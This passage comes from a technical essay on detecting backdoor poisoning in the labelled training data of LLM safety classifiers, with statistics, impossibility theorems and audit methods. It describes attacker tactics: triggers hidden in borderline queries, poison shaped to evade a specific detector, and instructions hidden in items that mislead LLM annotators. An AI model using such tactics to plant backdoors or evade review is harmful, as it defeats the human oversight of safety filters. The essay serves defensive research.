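or about 3.7 standard deviations in the running example.

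If the team reads every label that scores above 3.7, about four of those labels will be clean. If the poisoned scores are shifted by 3.7, about 16 of the 32 poisoned labels will also score above 3.7, so most of what the team reads will be poisoned and the pattern should soon be obvious. With a shift of 1.9, only about one poisoned label will score that high. Finding all 32 without any false alarms requires a shift of about √(2 log n) + √(2 log b), or 7.2, because the least suspicious poisoned label must score higher than the most suspicious clean one.

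These shifts can also describe a detector's quality. A randomly chosen poisoned label scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one 91% of the time with a shift of 1.9, and 99.6% of the time with a shift of 3.7. Li and colleagues measured how well JEV's lack of confidence predicted its mistakes. A wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one in 84% of comparisons, or 76% when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. If confidence followed the model's bell curves, these figures would correspond to shifts of 1.4 and 1.0. They give an idea of how far a real suspicion score might fall short, although JEV's mistakes were not poison.

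The boundary is also too optimistic for a dataset of this size, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples. In one of their examples, the signal is strong enough to detect in theory, but even with ten billion items its expected size is below the level that higher criticism typically reaches on clean data.

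Suppose the team has 33,000 labels and raises the alarm when six or more scores exceed 3.8. By a rough calculation, this rule gives a false alarm in about 3.5% of clean datasets. If 32 labels are poisoned and their scores shift by 1.9, the rule raises the alarm only about 12% of the time. The shift has to be about 3 before the rule detects roughly 90% of attacks. The gap between detecting that a dataset is poisoned and finding the poisoned labels is therefore smaller than the theory suggests, mainly because detection is harder in practice.

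The attacker gains again when the dataset grows and the poison count stays the same.

| Size of dataset | Typical highest clean score, √(2 log n) | Shift needed to detect 32 poisoned labels | Shift needed to pick them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

With b fixed, β approaches 1 as n grows. Both boundaries then approach r = 1, so the ratio of each shift to √(2 log n) also approaches 1. This happens slowly, and even at a billion labels the detection threshold is only 59% of √(2 log n). But as n grows, pooling weak evidence helps a defender less and less, and the defender eventually needs a detector that makes individual poisoned labels look as suspicious as the most suspicious clean ones.

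Higher criticism also loses its advantage over simpler methods when β is ¾ or more, because a test that uses only the highest score then has the same detection boundary. With 32 poisoned labels, β reaches ¾ when the dataset has about a million labels. Even at 33,000 labels, the advantage is small. Higher criticism requires a shift of 1.86, compared with 1.93 for the simpler test.

### Ordinary errors look suspicious too

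Real suspicion scores won't follow a perfect bell curve. The theory largely allows for this, because Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the boundary for much more general distributions and proved that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. But the defender has to know how clean scores are distributed, since higher criticism takes this distribution as known, as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out. Genetics researchers who use the method to look for a few relevant genes among thousands often find that the theoretical distribution fits badly, and they have to adjust the scores to the data.

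Label errors make this problem especially serious. Suppose the detector scores how wrong a label looks, for example by asking a second LLM. It will give high scores to many of the 1,650 ordinary errors as well as to the 32 poisoned labels. If the team compares these scores with those of correct labels, higher criticism will flag every dataset, whether or not it is poisoned. If the team allows for the usual number of wrong labels, it is counting errors again, with the difficulties described above.

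The figures of 1.9 and 3.7 therefore apply only to a score that separates poisoned labels from both ordinary errors and correct labels. That score has to use something that ordinary errors lack, such as a rare phrase that the poisoned items share or an unusual effect on the trained model.

### Errors that experts could defend

Some prompts have no clearly correct label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) took prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that a classifier found hard to judge, and had people label them again as safe or harmful. The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts. The people didn't agree well with each other either, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier trained on the new labels had an average F1 score of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for the old ones.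 The improvement is small, so many of the changed labels were probably matters of judgement.

It is less clear how much disagreement on ordinary, unselected data comes from borderline items. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, attributes many of the disagreements between GPT-4o and people to these items. Its evidence is that kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. That increase is small, so most of the disagreement remained.

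An attacker could put the trigger only in borderline queries and label them all "harmless". Any reviewer who questioned one of these labels could find an expert to defend it. In the random audit, the reviewers' sensitivity would be close to zero, so reading more labels would hardly help. An insider who was caught could also plausibly say that each label was an honest opinion.

The 32 labels would be much harder to defend as a group than one at a time. If experts were evenly divided on every item, the chance that 32 independent judgements would all be "harmless" is about one in four billion. But someone would first have to notice that the items belong together.

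This method probably weakens the attack. Bowers and colleagues mislabelled harmful queries, which strongly trained the classifier to rely on the trigger. A classifier that would have called half of the borderline queries harmless anyway learns less from seeing them labelled harmless, and may learn to use the trigger only when a query is borderline. It is unknown how many borderline labels an attacker would need to get a plainly dangerous request past the classifier.

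A separate "borderline" label, like the one in DT-Guard, makes the attack harder to hide, because labelling a doubtful item "safe" is then a mistake a reviewer can object to. Clearer guidelines help for the same reason. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people have different values. In one dataset, some people labelled a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Better instructions could correct that, and a clearer policy could settle some ambiguous cases, but neither would remove differences in values.

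### Errors that share a pattern

A team can detect poisoned labels by looking for the feature they share. Suppose a phrase appears in only six items and all six labels are wrong. If ordinary errors are independent and occur 5% of the time, the chance of this is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million. Even if the team searched a million phrases, it would have less than a 2% chance of finding such a coincidence in clean data. Six poisoned labels that share a phrase are therefore enough to detect, although even 32 would go unnoticed in an overall error count.

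It is hard to know which labels are wrong. An audit of 2,950 labels contains only about three of the 32 poisoned labels, and the chance that three labels are all wrong by accident is one in 8,000. If a million phrases each appeared in three audited items, about 125 of them would have three wrong labels by chance. The team can settle these cases with little effort by searching for the other items that contain each phrase and checking their labels. They would find 29 more wrong labels for the real trigger, but mostly correct labels for the accidental patterns.

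Looking for phrases that always appear with the same label, without checking anything, produces far too many false alarms because many innocent phrases, such as the name of a cake, appear only in harmless queries.

When the shared feature is a topic, modelling how an annotator behaves may reveal the pattern. Oesterling and colleagues created two artificial annotators by instructing GPT-4o to treat either weapons or drugs as safe. They trained a simple model on each annotator's labels, using a list of 483 concepts such as "ammunition" to describe the texts. Comparing the two models recovered the planted difference from the labels alone, as the concepts unique to one model were all about drugs and those unique to the other were all about weapons.

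That test was easy because each artificial annotator was supposed to mislabel a whole topic in a dataset about drugs and weapons. The simple models reproduced real LLM annotators' labels only 71% to 83% of the time on this dataset, so the simple models' own errors could easily hide 32 false labels in 33,000. The list of concepts would not include a secret phrase. The method is better suited to finding a backdoored annotator that misjudges a broad subject than a few edited labels.

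The figure of one in 64 million for six labels assumes that errors are independent. Ordinary errors can also form clusters, so a cluster is weaker evidence of an attack than that figure implies. It is still a good reason to look at the items, especially if they share a phrase unrelated to the correct label.

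## Why no detector works against every possible backdoor

A search for shared phrases misses an attack whose trigger is a topic, a writing style or some property that nobody on the team has thought of. Several proofs show that no detector can catch every kind of trigger. They don't make detection hopeless, because they cover far stranger attacks than anyone is likely to attempt. But any detector that works must rely on an assumption about the attack or the data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

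### What the defender knows

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) has the defender choose between two hypotheses, that a dataset is clean or that it is poisoned. Each example consists of an input and its label. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀, and poisoned ones come from another distribution, Pb. In a poisoned dataset, each example has probability f of being poisoned, so the examples follow the mixture (1 − f)P₀ + f·Pb. The dataset is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, so a defender who guesses is wrong half the time.

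Pichler and colleagues compare four defenders. The first has only the trained model and some clean examples. The second has the training data instead of the model, which is roughly the position of a labelling team with a set of carefully checked labels. The third has the training data and knows P₀ exactly, as if they had unlimited clean examples. The fourth also knows Pb, which tells them what the attack would look like. Each defender can do at least as well as the one before, so an attack that defeats one defender also defeats all the less informed ones.

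### A defender who knows the attack

The limit for the best-informed defender depends on how different poisoned examples are from clean ones. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

TV(P₀, Pb) = the maximum over A of |P₀(A) − Pb(A)|,

where A can be any set of possible examples. If 2% of clean examples and 90% of poisoned ones contain a certain word, the distance is at least 0.88. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same example.

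Any detection rule amounts to a list of datasets that the defender would call poisoned. The rule is right with probability ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀), where p₁ is the chance that a poisoned dataset is on the list and p₀ is the chance that a clean one is. The difference p₁ − p₀ can't exceed the total variation distance between poisoned and clean datasets. For a single example, that distance is only f × TV(P₀, Pb), because most examples in a poisoned dataset are clean. Examining N examples multiplies it by at most N. Therefore

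error ≥ ½ − (fN/2) × TV(P₀, Pb).

In a 330-label audit of the running example, fN is 0.32. Since the distance is at most 1, the error is at least 34%, even if the reviewers know the trigger. Reviewers can get close to this bound if poisoned examples never occur in clean data, by calling the dataset poisoned whenever they see one. They are then wrong only when the dataset is poisoned but the sample contains no poisoned examples, which happens about 36% of the time overall.

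For all 33,000 labels, fN is 32 and the formula gives an error of at least −15.5, which is uninformative because an error can't be negative. The bound already stops being useful at about 1,030 labels. A defender who knew the trigger and had the whole dataset could find the poison with a text search. More data doesn't solve the remaining problem, which is that the defender doesn't know what to search for.

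### A defender who does not know the attack

Suppose now that the defender has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, but knows nothing about Pb except that it is far from P₀. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detection method there is some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than a coin toss. More clean examples wouldn't help, because the defender already knows the exact distribution of clean data.

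In the proof, there are K possible examples, and clean data contains each of them equally often. The attacker secretly picks M of them at random and draws all the poison from this list. If M is a thousandth of K, the total variation distance between the clean and poison distributions is at least 0.999, so anyone with the list could easily recognise the poison. Without the list, each poisoned example looks like an ordinary one, and the only clue is that examples from a short list are more likely to repeat.

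Repeats are rare if the list is long. In the running example, the 32 poisoned examples form 496 pairs, so with a list of 50,000 examples, the chance that any pair matches is about 1%. When none match, the poisoned dataset follows the same distribution as a clean one, so any method's error, averaged over all possible lists, is at least 49.5%. If there are infinitely many possible examples, the attacker can make the list as long as they like, and the error rises to 50%.

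When K is finite but large, an error rate of α requires a training set of at least about

N = √(βK × ln(1/(2α))),

where β is the largest allowed value of 1 − TV(P₀, Pb). With α = 10% and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues find that a universal detector would need at least about ten examples for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements. It would need at least a billion for Adult, a census table that has about 49,000 records, and at least 10¹¹⁶ for black-and-white images of handwritten digits.

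Text is close to the infinite case. Even if every query had exactly 50 characters and used only letters and spaces, there would be 27⁵⁰ possible queries. By the same formula, the defender would need more than 10³⁴ labelled examples.

### An attack has to teach the model something

The poisoned examples on the hidden list are ordinary inputs with ordinary labels, and they have nothing in common except that the attacker chose them. A model trained on them would not learn a backdoor. The attack by Bowers and colleagues worked because its poisoned queries gave the classifier a pattern to learn. Real language is also far from uniformly distributed over all possible strings.

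*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) turns this reply into a theorem. Suppose information about the trigger reaches the model only through the training labels. If the attack works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned to recognise the trigger from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger could run the same procedure and learn to recognise it too.

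Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rows of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a large number in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In another version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models then got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but both they and the defenders' models performed at chance on new ones. The hidden list would fail the same way, because a model could memorise its training examples but not infer the rest of the list.

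The theorem is of limited help because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem would be more useful once reviewers had discovered a backdoor. If they had collected enough examples of a trigger based on writing style, which a text search can't find, they could train a classifier to look for more. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that such an attacker can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to someone with all the model's weights.

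Even an attack that is not a worst case can defeat a particular detector. In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues had a detector examine points on a plane along one fixed direction. The attacker knew this direction, and moved and relabelled points so that their distribution along it stayed the same. The detector found nothing unusual (p = 0.24), although the poison changed how the trained classifier divided the plane. The attacker poisoned about half of 150 points, and examining another direction might have exposed the attack, so the example is weak evidence about an attack on 32 labels. But it shows the danger of relying on one published test. Draganov and colleagues report a more realistic case, in which even someone who knew exactly how the poison had been made could not filter it out. The poison still worked after another model had paraphrased every example.

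### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a detector that works against every attack, but it allows detectors that work against some. For instance, a team can assume that the poisoned examples share a phrase of at most ten words and that their labels are wrong. These assumptions exclude the hidden list and let the team test each phrase in the dataset.

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising data that does not come from the usual source. Pichler and colleagues also show that if an assumption makes this task learnable from clean examples, a defender with enough of them can do almost as well as one who knows Pb. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that, without such an assumption, a similar impossibility result holds for the task on very general kinds of data.

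A defender can also reduce the number of possible examples by recording only a few properties of each. Pichler and colleagues prove that comparing frequencies works if there are few enough possibilities, but their guarantee depends on N × f², much like the error counts in the previous section. Even with only two kinds of example, guaranteeing a 10% error rate would require about 490 poisoned labels among 33,000. Far fewer can be enough if the property is rare in clean data, but the defender must have chosen the right property to check.

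### When a trigger looks like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion without the hidden list. Their argument has four steps:

1. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as showing a cat's ears.
2. A trigger is therefore a feature, since an input either contains it or doesn't.
3. Ordinary features can behave as triggers do. They can be rare, go with one label, and change the model's answer when someone adds them to another input.
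4. The same dataset could therefore be the work of an attacker or a natural collection with an unusual feature. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Only the third step needs evidence. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to label other pictures as cats when they added a hat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", though nobody had planted that trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts for most types of planted backdoor, including some in language models.

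These natural triggers cause false alarms in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, calls them natural trojans and warns that they may lead detectors to flag clean models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) reports that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models. Liu's remedy assumes that a planted trigger uses different features from those that normally separate the two classes. The remedy removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but the scanner then missed up to 30% more backdoors.

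Every defence needs some assumption of this kind. Khaddaj and colleagues list four that earlier defences make, often without stating them.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | The attacker designs the poison so that the groups overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The attacker uses something larger but natural-looking, such as a hat |
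| Training on the poison does not improve accuracy on clean examples | The attacker leaves the labels correct, so the poisoned examples also teach the model something true |
| The model can do without any feature rarer than the poison | The model needs some rare features to be accurate |

Under the last assumption, to be safe against 32 poisoned labels, the safety classifier would have to ignore any pattern that appears in 32 or fewer examples, including rare kinds of dangerous request. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding an example with the trigger changes the model's answers more than adding an example with any other equally common feature. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one. They base a detection algorithm on this assumption.

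*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in a game where the attacker alters a model directly. The defender receives a model and one input, and must say whether the input triggers a backdoor. If the attacker can choose everything, the original and altered models can swap roles, and the defender can't tell which is which. Christiano and colleagues broke this symmetry by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker had chosen the original model. Detection then becomes possible if the alteration affects a small enough share of inputs, but the permitted share shrinks as the class of models becomes more flexible. People don't choose trigger phrases at random, so this assumption is hard to justify for poisoned labels.

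### A phrase that rightly changes the label

The argument by Khaddaj and colleagues applies to a detector that receives only the data, but a labelling team also has a codebook. The cats with hats were correctly labelled, whereas a poisoned label is wrong according to the codebook. The team can therefore tell a planted phrase from a natural one if someone can judge what the label should be.

Suppose 32 queries in the running example ask how to kill weeds in a garden. They are correctly labelled "harmless", because killing weeds is harmless, but most other queries about killing are labelled "harmful". A program that uses only the words and labels can't distinguish these 32 queries from poisoned ones that share a trigger phrase.

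Harmless phrases that sound dangerous are common enough that *XSTest* (2023), a set of test questions for chatbots, has separate categories for dangerous-sounding words with a safe target and for those in a safe context. *aiXamine* (2025), which uses these questions to test models, gives the pair "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Changing a couple of words reverses the correct label, and an attacker wants a trigger to reverse the model's answer in the same way.

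Longer contexts can have the same effect. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a dataset of 450 queries in 45 categories, each paired with a safe and an unsafe context and judged by 21 people. The study left out one category where every query was unsafe in any context, and three where the context made no significant difference. In the other 41, the context could change whether people considered a query safe.

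The team can test a suspicious phrase by adding it to other harmful queries and checking whether they would then count as harmless under the codebook. A password-like string wouldn't change any correct label, but a claim to be a doctor is harder to judge. If such a claim can make a query harmless under the codebook, 32 "harmless" labels on doctors' questions may be correct; otherwise they may be poisoned. The test therefore assumes that the trigger leaves the correct label unchanged and that the codebook is clear enough to show this.

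Real attackers often make detection easier because they have a reason to choose an odd phrase with no bearing on the correct label. A common phrase would lead many users to set off the backdoor by accident, and clean examples containing it would weaken the attack. An insider who wants an excuse might still choose a phrase that sounds like a legitimate context.

### Spare capacity and robust training

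Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make the same assumption by defining a trigger as a change to the input that doesn't change its correct label. They find that whether a type of model can learn a backdoor depends on its memorization capacity. This is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs to which the model can give any of the 2ᵏ possible combinations of labels while still labeling ordinary data correctly.

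For example, a spam filter might give each of 50,000 words a weight and add up the weights of the words in an email. If ordinary emails use only 40,000 of the words, an attacker can use any of the other 10,000 weights for a backdoor without changing how the filter classifies ordinary emails. If ordinary data instead varies in every direction, this kind of filter can have a capacity of zero, because any change to its weights would make it misclassify some ordinary emails.

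Manoj and Blum prove that, by their definition of success, a backdoor attack is possible if and only if the model has the capacity to memorise a label for the triggered inputs. When an attack is possible, the number of poisoned examples sufficient for it does not depend on the amount of clean data. This agrees with the experiments in which the same number of poisoned examples worked in datasets of different sizes. The proof offers little hope of preventing backdoors in language models, which clearly have more capacity than an attack requires.

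They also describe how a defender who knows every kind of change the attacker might make can detect poison. The defender trains a model to give the same correct answer whichever of these changes the input contains. Suppose a harmful query has the label "harmful", but similar queries containing the trigger have the label "harmless". A model that must ignore the trigger can't fit both. If training fails, the defender knows something is wrong with the data, and if it succeeds, the model is resistant to the backdoor. In a test on handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poisoned examples.

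This guarantee assumes that some model could fit the clean data perfectly. Ordinary label errors break that assumption, because training would then fail to fit the data even if no one had poisoned it.

Manoj and Blum prove that, under their assumptions, training a model that resists poisoned labels is nearly equivalent to filtering them out. If a filter removes enough of the poison, robust training on the remaining data gives a resistant model. Conversely, a team with a method that produces a resistant model can use it to filter the data, intuitively by discarding examples whose labels differ from the model's predictions. The proofs allow up to a third of the data to be poisoned in one direction of the equivalence and up to a sixth in the other. The filter doesn't have to find every poisoned example, but a team with a training method that reliably resists backdoors could use it to find most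 of the harmful ones.

A real attacker will probably use one simple trigger, so the defender only needs protection against a set of changes that includes that trigger. "Any inserted phrase" is too broad a set, because it includes phrases that turn a question about killing a person into one about killing weeds, and a model trained to ignore those would get ordinary queries wrong. "Any password-like string" avoids this problem but doesn't protect against a trigger based on topic or style.

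## Checking every label by machine and choosing what people read

A random audit has to cover thousands of labels because it is equally likely to pick any of them. A team can do much better by having a second model relabel the whole dataset and people read only the items on which the two models disagree. The team doesn't need to know the trigger, but this method assumes that the poisoned labels are wrong under the codebook and that the second model can label those items correctly.

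### Relabelling with a second model

The second model should receive the codebook and the item but not the existing label, which might influence its answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) follows this rule for a set of medical calculations. Five copies of a Gemini agent calculated each answer from the patient's details and the question alone. A program then compared their joint answer with the original label to decide which cases physicians should recalculate.

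The people who settle the disagreements should also judge each example before seeing its labels, as annotators did for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for classifying speakers from their words.

In the running example, suppose that the second model disputes 90% of the poisoned labels and 5% of the rest. The number of flagged labels is then

0.9 × 32 + 0.05 × 32,968 ≈ 29 + 1,648 ≈ 1,680.

About 1.7% of the flagged labels are poisoned, compared with 0.1% of the whole dataset. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the flagged labels, or 168, sees at least one poisoned label with probability 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. For 168 labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, the chance is about 15%. The 168 flagged labels contain about three poisoned ones on average, as many as 2,950 labels drawn at random from the whole dataset.

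The team could also read the whole flagged set. At 54 seconds per label, this would take one person about 25 hours, and a perfect reviewer would find all 29 poisoned labels in it. The three poisoned labels left in the dataset would probably be too few for the attack to work.

The team still has to read more labels as the dataset grows. With 32 poisoned labels among a million, the second model would flag about 50,000, and the team would have to read about 5,000 of those for a 95% chance of reading at least one poisoned label. With a random audit, they would have to read about 89,000.

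The assumed 5% is optimistic. With two possible labels, two models that each make independent mistakes on 5% of items will disagree on 9.5%. The flagged set then grows to about 3,160 labels, and a tenth of it to 316. Disagreement can be much higher. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs relabel four datasets on whether one text is consistent with another. The models' combined answer differed from the original label on 17.5% to 39.4% of items. Even at 39.4%, a tenth of the flagged set would be about 1,300 labels, less than half of what a random audit needs.

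Experts who saw neither label agreed with the models in roughly 28% to 62% of these disputes, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right over two-thirds of the time. A team that can't read every disputed label could therefore start with the ones where the models are most confident.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested how much a good reading order helps. The two datasets pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and about 42% of the translations the team checked were wrong. A Gemma model judged each translation and suggested corrections. A simulated reviewer then read the doubtful items first, then those Gemma had rejected, then those it had accepted. To make 90% of the entries correct, the reviewer had to read about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS, compared with 76% when reading the original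 data in random order. Part of the gain came from Gemma's corrections, which were already in the data when the reviewer started.

Such results don't carry over directly to a search for poison. More than 97% of the translations Gemma accepted were correct, but even a 1% error rate would be ten times the poison fraction in the running example. The second model also shouldn't overwrite labels by itself. When Brunello and colleagues tested automatic correction on a dataset with no known errors, the models lowered accuracy by up to five percentage points. A five-point loss in the running example would add 1,650 wrong labels in an attempt to remove 32 poisoned ones.

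### When both models make the same mistake

The gain from relabelling depends on how much more often the second model disagrees with poisoned labels than with other labels. The next table keeps the disagreement rate at 5% for other labels and varies it for poisoned ones.

| Share of poisoned labels disputed | Poisoned labels in the flagged set | Chance that reading 168 flagged labels meets one |
|---|---|---|
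| 90% | 29 | 95% |
| 50% | 16 | 81% |
| 20% | 6 | 48% |
| 5% | 1 or 2 | 15% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

Reading flagged labels is no better than reading random ones at 5%, and it is worse at 0%, because every label the team reads is then clean. The extremes are also more likely than they appear in the table, since the 32 labels share a trigger and a model that accepts one may accept them all.

LLMs often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Before choosing a model, a team should therefore compare the candidates' mistakes on items with known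 answers.

Using a second, independently trained model helps less when the text itself causes the mistake. An instruction hidden in an item can mislead any annotator that follows it. The trigger phrase that Bowers and colleagues used included a reason to let the message through, and a second model might accept that reason too. A team could label each item several times, leaving out a different sentence each time, and flag items whose label changes when one sentence is removed. This would take several times as much labeling, and it would also flag many items in which the context rightly changes the label.

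### Checking the labels that nobody disputed

People who read only disputed labels learn nothing about the others. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that decides what people read. Suppose two datasets have the same disputed items, but the undisputed labels are all right in one and all wrong in the other. A reviewer who reads only the disputed items sees the same thing in both cases, so no calculation based on those items can put an upper limit on the number of missed errors.

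The team therefore also has to sample the undisputed labels. If there are N₀ of them, reliably ruling out m missed errors requires reading a number of them proportional to N₀/m, even if the team chooses each one based on earlier results. Ordinary random sampling comes within a constant factor of this minimum.

In the running example, N₀ is about 31,320. To be 95% confident that these labels don't include all 32 poisoned ones, perfect reviewers would have to read about 2,800 of them and find no poison. That is almost as many as the 2,950 in a random audit of the whole dataset. Relabelling greatly reduces the reading needed to find poison if the second model recognises it, but hardly reduces the reading needed to rule poison out if the model doesn't. Ruling out as few as three missed labels would take about 19,800 readings.

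The guarantee holds only if the team stops changing the filter before anyone reads the sample. If a reviewer finds an error the filter missed and the filter is then improved, the team must draw a new sample to check the improved version.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound, combined both kinds of checking. Two LLMs marked the errors in each piece of reasoning, and people reviewed the disagreements and spot-checked the cases where the LLMs agreed. In the spot-check, two people agreed on where the errors were more than 95% of the time. But their agreement is only indirect evidence that the LLMs were right, and a small spot-check would probably miss a few dozen poisoned items in a large dataset.

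### Methods for finding noisy labels

Researchers have long searched for ordinary label errors by training a model on the data and looking for labels to which it gives a low probability. Confident learning, a well-known example, splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model is used to check labels it was trained on. It then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give to that class for items labelled with it. If the threshold for "harmful" is 0.9, a query labelled "harmless" is suspect when the model gives it a 0.95 probability of being harmful.

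Other methods watch a single model while it trains on all the data, because models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared both approaches on images and tables. The most reliable method averaged the model's probabilities over the whole of training, converted the averages back to scores, and calculated

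margin = highest score of any other class − score of the assigned label.

A large margin suggests a wrong label. No method did best in every test. The tests let each method flag exactly as many items as there were wrong labels, a number that defenders don't know.

These methods are better at finding isolated errors than a backdoor. If a team splits the dataset in the running example into five parts and trains each model on four of them, each model sees about 26 of the 32 poisoned labels. The model may learn the backdoor from those and then predict "harmless" for the other six, so their false labels look correct. Watching one model during training has a similar weakness if the model learns the trigger early, as it would any other useful pattern.

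Dey and Islam measured this effect on their image data, in which the attacker had flipped 3% of the labels. For each image, they counted how many of the most similar images had a different label. When they judged similarity by the internal features of a model trained on the false labels, a false label looked more suspicious than a correct one in only 54.6% of comparisons for the dog-to-cat attack. The figure was 96.7% when they used DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels. It was 99.5% when they retrained the first model on correct labels, so the problem was that the model had learned the false ones.

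They also compared each image with the average for each class. With DINOv2's features, this check caught 90% of the false labels in the dog-to-cat attack while flagging 2,082 clean images, about 4.3% of them. These rates are close to the 90% and 5% assumed for the second model above. A check based on the poisoned model's training errors had to flag 29,393 clean images to catch as many false labels.

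A check that ranks false labels well overall may still give poor protection. Confident learning had a slightly better overall ranking than the class-average check, 95.9% against 95.1%. But when Dey and Islam removed the 2,728 images each method ranked most suspicious, the model trained on the remaining data misclassified 67.3% of triggered images after confident learning and 25.7% after the class-average check. Confident learning did worse at the top of its list, the only part that affects what a team removes or reads. However, when the attacker chose labels specifically to evade the class-average check, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder comparison with similar images still found 58.5%.

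A text version would need an independent language model to measure similarity. It might also need to compare each item with many others, because if 32 poisoned queries share a long phrase, the 20 queries most similar to any one of them could all be poisoned, and their labels would agree.

### Word counts, LLM review and rewriting

In a word-frequency comparison, a program counts how often each word appears in the dataset and in trusted data of the same kind, then flags items with words that are unexpectedly common. Because it ignores the labels, it can find a secret phrase even when every label is correct, so it catches some clean-label attacks that relabelling would miss. It can't find a trigger made of ordinary words or based on a topic, and new slang or a new product name can cause false alarms.

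A team can also have an LLM read each example and report anything suspicious. The result depends heavily on what the LLM is prompted to look for. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) tested this on transcripts from training an AI agent, where the sign of the attack was unauthorised tool use. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, but none for unauthorised tool use. A Claude Haiku model with the best of several prompts flagged 22 items, one of which was a real case.

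One correct flag in 22 is a higher share than the 1.7% in the relabelling example, so it isn't necessarily a bad result. But it doesn't show how many cases the reviewer missed. A search for unusual tool calls would probably have caught the attack, while a general search for harmful content could easily have missed it.

LLM reviewers can also search for themes across examples. For *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested one method in which an LLM read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and then removed matching items from the whole dataset. This would be unreliable in the running example, because a random sample of 1,000 labels has only about a 25% chance of including two or more of the 32 poisoned ones.

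Rewriting the training data is meant to remove the poison without having to find it. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had an LLM rewrite every training example, using similar harmless examples as a guide. They tested five backdoors on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7% with the guiding examples, and to 40.2% without them.

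These backdoors made chatbots give harmful answers, which rewriting can repair, but rewriting the text can't correct a wrong class label. If the rewriter removes the trigger phrase from a poisoned query, the query is still harmful and still labeled "harmless". The backdoor may disappear, but 32 ordinary label errors remain. Making the harmful queries harmless would also ruin the data for a safety classifier, which needs thousands of harmful queries to learn from.

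| Check | Poison it can find or weaken | Poison it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling by a second model | False labels that the second model recognises | Correct labels on altered text, and mistakes that both models make |
| Noisy-label methods that use the trained model | Isolated false labels | False labels that share a trigger the model has learned |
| Comparison with similar items, using an independent model | False labels on items that resemble correctly labelled ones | Correct labels on altered text, and borderline items |
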